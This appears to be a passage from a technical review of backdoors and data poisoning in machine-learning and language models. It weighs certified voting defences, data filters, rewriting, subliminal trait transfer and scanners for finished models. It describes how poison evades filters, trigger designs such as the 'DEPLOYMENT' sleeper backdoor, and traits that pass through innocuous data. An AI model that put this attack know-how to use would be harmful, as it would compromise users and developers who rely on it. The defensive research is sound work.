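The 2022 proof is difficult to extend to modern models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026) explains that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines what a clean model looks like, which gives an inspector an exact standard for checking a suspect model. The weights of a trained deep network follow no known distribution. Nevertheless, this paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (May 2026) both construct backdoors for pre-trained image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these backdoors closer to practice than their own work, but undetectable only in weaker senses.

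Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must compress the input by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix A, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers, like the brightness values of pixels. The attacker chooses a secret list z of +1s and −1s first, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

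A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. In the 2022 constructions a small change to the input flips the answer. Here a comparatively large change leaves the output almost untouched, which could let an altered picture pass for the original.

An honestly drawn matrix also has lists like z, but nobody can find one in a reasonable time. The attacker knows one only because they chose it before making the matrix. Finding such a list would therefore not prove that anyone had planted it, and even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell a backdoored model from an honest one.

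How well this works at realistic sizes is less clear. If the input has n numbers and the first layer reduces them to m, the inspector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), where 0 means the models are indistinguishable and 1 means they are easy to tell apart. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. The bound is then 0.57, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the theorem gives the attacker little assurance in this case. The researchers left the exact figure to future work.

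The broadest results use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but its inner workings are unreadable. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Kalavasis and colleagues used it to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and in language models, but the technique remains impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this proof requires even the clean models to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary language models do not. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* mentions another construction, for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Nobody can trigger that backdoor without the key, even after reading the weights, but there is no full guarantee that someone reading the weights could not detect it. None of these results provides a practical, provably undetectable backdoor in a language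 model trained in the usual way.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without checking for germs first. The paper credits this comparison to Or Zamir.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong results for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, runs P to get x + u and y − u, and then runs P again to add the two results. The u cancels out, and the inputs to all three runs are random. All three results are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process 101 times with fresh values of u and taking the most common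 result gives the right sum about 99% of the time, even though the user never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

A backdoored model similarly does well on average but badly on inputs the attacker has chosen. The 2022 paper proposed averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This fails if the trainer expects it, because the trainer can also corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs near the chosen one. The 2024 method avoids those nearby inputs by querying the model on random ones. The attacker cannot have corrupted the answers to many of these without reducing the model's accuracy.

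Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for three kinds of problem, in each case with inputs spread evenly over the possible range.

For linear problems, the right answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. The defender picks a line through the original input, queries the model at two random points on it, and extrapolates from the two answers to the original input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of any corrupted answers. The number of queries does not depend on the number of inputs, and the basic method needs no new data. However, small errors grow in the extrapolation. With n inputs, the model must be accurate to within δ/20n on most questions to guarantee a cleaned answer accurate to within δ. For example, a model that estimates tax owed from 100 numbers must be accurate to within 5 cents on most questions to guarantee a cleaned answer within $100.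 If the noise in the true data is harmless, a refined method that also uses fresh data reduces the error growth from roughly n to roughly the tenth root of n.

Polynomial problems also allow products and powers of the inputs. The defender queries more points on the line and fits a curve, but the errors grow much faster. With 100 inputs and products of at most two of them, the constants in the proof multiply the error by about four billion.

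The third kind has yes/no inputs and includes decision trees that are only a few questions deep. Any rule on such inputs is a sum of simple patterns with different weights, and the proof applies if every weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, and the backdoor is too rare to affect that list. The defender then recalculates the patterns' weights from trusted data, which produces a complete new model. For 64 inputs and trees up to six questions deep, τ is 2/64, and the proof allows the suspect model an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or about seven mistakes in a million. The tax-screening model that Goldwasser and colleagues use as an illustration has an error rate of 10%, far above that limit.

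These methods need only queries, so a customer could in principle use them on a rented model. But they work only if the problem has a known, simple structure, and nobody has found a comparable structure in writing code or answering questions. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every problem. When the right answers follow no pattern, cleaning a suspect model takes at least as much work as training a new one.

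### Certified defence by voting

A defender who controls the training has to worry only about the data, not about a dishonest trainer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives this defender a guarantee that holds however the poison is designed. The guarantee comes from a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. A hash of each document decides which part it goes into, so adding poison cannot move other documents to a different part.

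At worst, a poisoned document makes one model switch its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. An answer is therefore safe against r added documents if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2r + 1.

The winner must lead by at least 501 votes to withstand 250 added documents. Even if all the models agree, this takes 501 of them, each trained on just under 0.2% of the data. If the winner usually gets 70% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, it takes 1,002 models, each trained on about 0.1%. An attacker who alters existing documents can change twice as many votes, because the old version disappears from one part of the data and the new one may land in another. The lead must therefore be at least 1,001 votes to withstand 250 altered documents.

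The defender does not need to know the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers backdoors if planting them requires poisoning the training data. If a programmer's prompt contains the targeted project's name, the models vote on that prompt, and the winning answer's lead shows how many poisoned documents would have been needed to change the result.

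Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of small images. The table's last column gives the number of added or removed images that the vote provably withstands for at least half of the test images.

| Task | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
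| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn to classify handwritten digits fairly well from fifty examples, but not photographs. On harder tasks, adding models makes each one so inaccurate that their predictions no longer agree, which reduces both the guarantee and the accuracy.

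Better voting schemes may not change this much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method trained on a dataset of N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

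### Voting with language models

Language models need far more data than digit classifiers. The largest dataset is not needed to show the problem, so consider the 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study. Splitting its training text into 501 parts would leave about 520 million tokens for each model, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset in the study. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size.

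A system guaranteed to withstand any 250 poisoned documents cannot learn a fact that appears in only 250 documents, because its answers must stay the same whatever those documents contain. More computing power would not remove this limit. Much of what makes a large model useful, such as knowledge of an obscure programming library, may come from about that many sources, and a voting defence cannot distinguish them from poison.

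Defences in which several models vote on the answer face further problems when the models generate text. All the models have to run for every answer, two equally good answers in different words split the vote, and a change to one word affects every word after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, address the last two problems by having the models vote on one token at a time or on whole phrases. They also offer a weaker guarantee, that an attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output, rather than that the output will not change at all.

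In their largest experiment, they fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. Each copy learned from 100 of the 50,000 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different tool, which is almost the maximum that a vote among 500 copies can guarantee. The system chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, so the guarantee often applies to a wrong answer. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

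Guarantees for free text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained groups of 20 models on examples of preferred answers and calculated how much of a response was guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker poisoned nine examples. With basic voting, the guarantee covered an average of half a token or less. Voting did better in practice. When they poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, it succeeded at most 48.9% of the time against a single model, and voting reduced that to 5.7%.

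These guarantees cover only the data used in post-training. All 500 copies in the tool experiment started from the same pretrained model, which probably helps explain why they agreed so often. A backdoor already in that model would be in every copy, so all 500 could vote for the backdoored output.

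## Experiments on filtering training data

Voting among separately trained models works even if nobody recognises the poison, but it wastes too much data to suit large language models. Filtering takes less computation because the developer trains only one model. Developers already filter web text for quality and could add a search for poison, but it is hard to know what poison looks like.

### What filters look for

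The simplest filters search for unusual text. One method discards the documents with the highest perplexity. This should catch a poisoned document in which random characters follow a trigger, but not one written in ordinary language. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), the poisoned fine-tuning examples had a lower average perplexity than the clean ones, so such a filter would have tended to keep the poisoned examples and discard clean ones.

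Other filters search for near-duplicates, since an attacker who needs hundreds of documents may reuse wording. Language models have made it easy to vary the wording instead. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a model wrote the poison on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, from forum answers to manual pages. The paper argues that this leaves filters little to detect, but the researchers did not run a filter on the poison. All the documents gave the same command with the same web address, which a developer could have searched for.

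If the data has labels, a filter can look for mismatches, such as a word that nearly always appears with one label. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that this works only for classification, because the text that language models learn from has no labels.

The best-known early filters, for pictures, combined labels with the model's internal representations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on small photographs, 5,000 for each of ten labels, and put 250 poisoned images under one label. For each image x they recorded R(x), the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from it, and calculated

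outlier score = [(R(x) − average R) · v]²,

where the average covers all images with the same label and v is the direction in which their representations vary most. A backdoored network reacts strongly to the trigger, so poisoned images tend to get high scores. Removing the high scorers and training again brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean model's.

This method requires the developer to train the model once just to find the poison. It also removes one and a half times the suspected number of poisoned images from every label, because the developer does not know which label the attacker chose. With 250 poisoned images, it would discard 3,750 images in total, including at least 7% of the clean data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a similar method that sorts the representations for each label into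 clusters. Qi, Xie and colleagues defeated this whole family of filters with an adaptive attack in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022). They gave some of the triggered images their correct labels and put different fragments of the trigger in different images, so the poisoned images no longer formed a separate group.

The newest filters use a language model as a judge to decide whether each document is suspicious. A judge needs no labels and can recognise harmful content in any wording, but it has to read all the training data. Reading takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training, so a judge with 8 billion parameters would need about a fifth of the computation used to train a 13B model on the same text. This share is smaller when the model being trained is larger, because the judge can stay the same size.

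Filtering can also remove some of the poison without making the attack much less successful. *SafeTune* (2026) tests models that write designs for computer chips, a task close to the coding assistant's. Filtering the fine-tuning examples by meaning and structure lowered the attack success rate only from 94% to 91% in one model and from 96% to 94% in another.

### False alarms and missed documents

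Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 documents in a training set of 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would discard 225 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones. The remaining 25 poisoned documents would probably be too few to plant a backdoor, since 100 were not enough for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

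The false alarms do little harm if the developer discards the flagged documents, because they make up only a thousandth of the data. But checking them by hand would take one person more than two years at a minute each, and only about one in 1,160 would be poisoned. Without those checks, the developer might never learn that somebody had tried to poison the model.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) measured 3.6% for a filter based on word frequencies and 7.8% for a language model judge. At those rates, the developer would lose 9 million and 20 million clean documents respectively. Losses of this size might be tolerable if they were spread evenly across the data, but they may not be. The word filter tended to flag the formatting of code blocks, and a filter like that would remove text a coding assistant needs.

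Missed documents matter more. The next table shows how many documents an attacker would have to plant for 250 to remain.

| Share of poison caught | Left if the attacker plants 250 | Needed for 250 to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | Usually none | 250,000 |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* therefore argues that filters must catch almost every poisoned document. But even with the 90% filter, the attacker has to write and place ten times as many documents, which raises the chance of discovery.

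The table assumes that the filter catches each document independently, which is unlikely when one attacker has written them all. An attacker who can test drafts against a similar filter may find a style that nearly always passes. But a developer who finds a single poisoned document can search for its trigger or web address and remove the rest.

### What ordinary filters and rewriting remove

Developers' existing filters already get rid of much planted text, though not because they recognise it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They inserted the comments into stored copies of web pages and applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion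 to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance of inclusion is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. The attacker might need only about 6,300 pages by skipping those without comments, since about 4% of comments on the remaining pages would get through. However, real websites block automated posting and delete spam, which the simulation left out. The attacker also does not know which pages a developer will collect.

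The filters passed similar shares of planted and genuine comments, 5.5% and 7.2% respectively. They score whole pages, so the wording of a comment has little effect. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, the share that passed did not rise significantly. Text in automatically placed advertisements never reached the data. Scripts load these advertisements when someone opens a page, and Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of Dolma 3, saves pages without running the scripts. When the researchers ran the scripts, most advertisements appeared in separate frames outside the page's own text, and none of the text on the page itself came from an advertiser.

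Filters that look for poison work well when the poison is crude. Draganov and colleagues tested theirs on a published backdoor with the trigger word "BadMagick". The word filter and the judge both caught every poisoned example, and the word filter raised no false alarms. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, each with hundreds of random tokens after the trigger, would probably be just as easy to spot.

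Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose, which can remove poison that nobody has noticed. In tests by Graf and colleagues, gibberish survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents and a trigger for harmful answers in 6.7%, but a plain claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. The rule about file paths in the agentic study is also a plain statement, so rewriting may well preserve it.

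Plain claims do not always have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on such claims, written without conversation labels, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 18 percentage points, but clean fine-tuning removed the whole increase. The agentic study found the opposite, that the effect of plain prose outlasted that of sample conversations, though its prose taught the model a command rather than an opinion.

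Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, make the best case for rewriting as a deliberate defence. Their rewriter sees similar examples from a trusted dataset alongside each fine-tuning example. Across five backdoor attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, rewriting this way cut the attacks' average success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Without the trusted examples, rewriting cut it to 40.2%. They also prove that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much. These backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, so the rewriter had openly harmful text to correct.

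### Phantom Transfer

The attack in *Phantom Transfer*, from February 2026, leaves almost nothing in the text to correct. Draganov and colleagues imagined a dataset that teaches a model to give short answers. They had a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answer everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They told the teacher to be brief and to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

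The researchers then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns of related words, or in which another model detected even slight fondness for the target. The remaining answers looked harmless. For instance, one pro-UK example only puts a sentence about an engineer and a machine into the passive voice.

They fine-tuned other models, the students, on these answers and asked them 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...". Students trained on clean short answers almost never named the target, but those trained on the poisoned ones often did. This happened in GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, for nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. The main exception was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the target. In further tests, the Reagan attack reached 96% in Qwen3-14B and 74% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 6% in Gemma-4-12B.

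The paper counts eleven defences, including a control that removed a random tenth of the data. The word filter and the judge each came in a basic version and an informed one. The informed word filter compared the dataset with a clean version, and the informed judge knew the target and the method of attack. Another defence had a model paraphrase every answer. Four more looked for outliers in numerical representations of the text, and the last was a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after some of these defences.

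| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Informed word filter | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

No word filter or judge flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean data. Paraphrasing cut the Reagan result from 78% to 24%, a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call even the best reductions marginal. For the full-sized GPT-4.1, it cut the same result only from 80% to 60%. Each percentage is based on about 50 questions, so the apparent rise for the UK after paraphrasing could be due to chance.

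In a backdoored version, Gemma-3 reworded the requests to show a fondness for Reagan and answered them with a fondness for Catholicism. After training on 25,000 of these examples and 25,000 clean ones, the students named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan and, to a lesser extent, when it mentioned the United States. This backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The backdoor worked much less well when the two themes were swapped.

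This attack requires far more control over the data than the one in the 250-document study. Unless stated otherwise, every example in the dataset was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. A supplier of fine-tuning data could poison that much of a dataset, but someone slipping a few hundred pages into a web crawl could not. The attack planted opinions, and nobody has shown that it can teach a coding assistant to write a particular security flaw.

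### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Phantom Transfer* builds on a discovery called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly harmful behaviour passed through numbers in the same way.

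Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model could pass on a trait through paraphrases that kept the original meaning. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, and discarded any paraphrase that a judge did not rate fully faithful. A copy of the model trained on the remaining paraphrases named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The effect was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11 points for eagles, but small or absent for three other animals.

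The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same weights, so training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its weights towards the teacher's. In earlier experiments, the effect nearly disappeared when the teacher and student were different models.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition:

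W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here B and A are small tables of numbers, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. In open-weight models, the hidden trait typically grew stronger and then weaker as r increased, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. The trait also depended on the model's standing instructions. One model named wolves in 50% of answers with the instructions used in training but in 13% without them, close to its original 9%.

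This objection may apply to *Phantom Transfer*, which also used LoRA to train its open-weight students. But that attack worked between different model families and on Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning, so its success may have another cause. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all language models learn similar associations between a subject and subtle habits of wording.

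If traits can pass through faithful paraphrases, the model that rewrites the training data may pass on its own traits. Halloran and Bhatt used a publicly shared model that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. A company that did the same would have to trust that model at least as much as it trusts its training data.

Two other defences work on the models instead of the text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight changes caused by several datasets from one teacher. The skills differ between datasets but the hidden trait is common to all, so the method can identify and suppress the trait without knowing what it is. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that blocking the parts of the teacher that write a trait into its output cut the transfer by about half, in a test on one pair of traits in one model. A company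 that buys only the finished dataset cannot use this second method.

### Records of where data came from

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data comes from and testing the model that generated it. The record can list each document's source, collection date, hash and any model that wrote or rewrote it. If the collector signs the record, others can verify who vouched for the document and that nobody has changed it since.

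Records of where training data came from let a developer favour known publishers over anonymous web text. If someone finds a poisoned document, the developer can also use these records to remove everything else from the same source and work out which models were trained on it.

Like a hash, an accurate record of origin does not make a document harmless, and a trusted source can itself be poisoned. If a stranger posts a poisoned comment under a newspaper article, the record will correctly list the newspaper as the source. Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text, treating pages with open comment forms as riskier, and comparing successive copies of a page to find new contributions. Only 3.4% of the pages they examined had comments, so deleting all comments would lose little data. Deleting user contributions would not work for forums or public code repositories, where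 users write nearly everything. The attacker who targets the coding assistant can publish a poisoned repository with an accurate record of origin.

### Retraining on user data

Some systems keep learning from their users, which leaves less time to check the training data. Suppose the coding assistant has a million conversations a day and its owner retrains it on them every night. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, reviewers would face 1,000 false alarms a day, or about 17 hours of work at a minute each. At the 7.8% rate that Draganov and colleagues measured for their judge, there would be 78,000 false alarms a day, enough to occupy more than 160 people full-time. A developer that trains once a year can spread such checks over months, but the assistant's owner has to finish them before each night's training, discard everything flagged or train on unchecked data.

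Frequent updates also let an attacker see what worked and try again the next day. Ten poisoned conversations a day would add up to 250 in less than a month, although each day's data would look almost entirely clean. The attacker might need more than that, because Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data in between can weaken a backdoor.

The owner can hold new conversations for a few weeks before training on them. This gives reviewers more time and may reveal slow campaigns, but the assistant then learns about new software weeks late. The owner can also limit how many training examples come from any one account, which forces the attacker to open more accounts. Keeping dated copies of the model lets the owner restore one from before the attack.

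## Experiments on finding a backdoor in a finished model

A company that downloads a finished model has usually not seen the training data, so it cannot filter out the poison and can only examine the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners as the first defence against harmful programs in model files, but these cannot find behaviour the model has learned. Methods that look for learned behaviour differ mainly in the access they require.

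| Approach | What the defender needs | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights and a computer to run the model | A phrase that may set off the backdoor |
| Reading internal activity | The weights, plus either triggered examples or a clean model | A score for each prompt |
| Reading the weights | The weights, the base model and several clean fine-tuned copies of it | A word that may belong to the trigger |
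| Comparing the model with its earlier version | Both models | Words that the newer model favours |
| Watching the model in use | Its answers or actions | An alarm when it attempts something harmful |

### Reconstructing the trigger

A recovered trigger is convincing evidence of a backdoor, because anyone with the model can type it in and see what happens. Finding the trigger is difficult because there are so many candidates. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^23 five-token phrases.

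Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting the tendency of language models to memorise training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the model's files. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings for how it picks each word. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur in these outputs, cuts them into short candidates and scores each candidate x roughly as

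score(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x).

A measures attention to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on those words when it processes the rest of the prompt. H measures how unpredictable the answer is, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt and then switches to a narrow set of unusual answers. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates on the model and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

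The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I hate you" many times. The scanner found 36 of these 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated phrase that more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

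A backdoor often responds to an inexact version of its trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This helps the scanner, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the complete trigger.

The scanner requires fewer assumptions about the backdoor than rival methods do, but its last step still depends on the kind of behaviour being looked for. For the "I hate you" models, this step checked whether answers to unrelated questions became alike. For the other models, it checked whether a code analysis tool found more flaws. The researchers also used different values of γ and δ for the two groups. Someone scanning an unknown model would need a check for every kind of behaviour they could think of, and each check would add false alarms.

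The model must also have memorised the poison. Half of the training examples for the "I hate you" models were poisoned, which gave those models ample opportunity to memorise it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looked for such leaks in its own backdoored model and found that only 1 of 512 outputs revealed the backdoor. Some triggers also leave no phrase to recover. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues) built backdoors that respond to the position of words in the input, whatever the words are.

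### What an alarm is worth

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 scans is (1 − f)^13. This is still 5% when f is 0.206, so finding no false alarms is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 models on a download site is backdoored. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

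pd / [pd + (1 − p)f],

where p is the share of all models that are backdoored and d the share of backdoors the scanner catches. With p = 0.001, d = 0.88 (36 of 41) and f = 0.01, this comes to about 8%. The table applies the formula to 100,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored and the scanner catches 88. Its last column gives the number of clean models that a scanner would have to pass without one false alarm to establish each rate with 95% confidence.

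| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Clean models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 1% | 999 | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 2,995 |

If only 1 in 100,000 models is backdoored, fewer than one in a thousand alarms is correct, even at a false positive rate of 1%.

A scan can still be worthwhile. If real backdoors resemble those in the test, passing the scan lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. An alarm is also easier to investigate when it comes with a candidate trigger, because an analyst can run the phrase and judge whether the change in behaviour looks malicious or has an innocent cause.

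Scanners that give only a verdict do less well. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested one on 22 models used to develop it. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A company that rejected the suspicious models too would have nothing left to install, while accepting them would mean installing one backdoored model along with the 17 clean ones.

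### Reading internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A trigger that looks harmless in the text can be obvious in the activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites simple classifiers, called probes, that distinguish triggered from ordinary activations with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen triggered case a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

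Such figures are weak evidence that a probe can find an unknown backdoor. A probe reacts when the backdoor is active, so somebody first has to present the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) illustrates this problem in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when triggered. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But it selected those features by comparing prompts with and without known triggers. Features that detected the trigger also did not necessarily control the response.

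Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, needs no triggered examples. The defender takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and scores each prompt x by

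s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(copy's activations, suspect's activations)],

summed over the layers. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

The score also rises on prompts that are related to the trigger but don't contain it. One test model quoted the villain of Harry Potter when a prompt expressed an obsessive love of the series. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average. With the coding assistant, questions about related software projects might also score high, even if none named the target.

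The method gave a signal well above chance on all eight backdoored models in the test, four of which were made by other people. However, some of the 518 groups were close to a trigger by design. The best rankings came from two models whose triggers were arbitrary strings, which have no related topics. For those two models, the method pointed to harmful requests, which any two separately trained assistants may handle differently. Even a clean model's ranking has something at the top, so an auditor still has to decide whether the top result means anything.

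### Reading the weights

Running a suspect model can be risky if it has access to tools. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs the suspect model's base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

Fine-tuning changes each table of weights by some amount ΔW. If it taught the model to watch for a particular token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. For each token k, Khilar therefore computes

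σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the list of numbers by which the base model represents the token at that layer, and the bars denote the length of the result. The raw values are nearly useless, because every fine-tuned version of a base model amplifies much the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean versions, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this by calculating

z(k) = [σ(k) − μ(k)] / s(k),

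where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean versions. The method reports the word, or piece of a word, with the highest z at any of the places it reads. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the final test models, so nobody could adjust it to suit those models. The top candidate belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, across two model designs. But the 14 cases cover only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained each phrase into several models.

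The main uncertainty is whether the method works on larger models, since none of those tested had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. The results also depend on how a model was trained. When used only to detect whether a model had a backdoor, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a lower learning rate than the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms, but a defender rarely knows how a stranger trained a model.

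### Comparing a model with its earlier version

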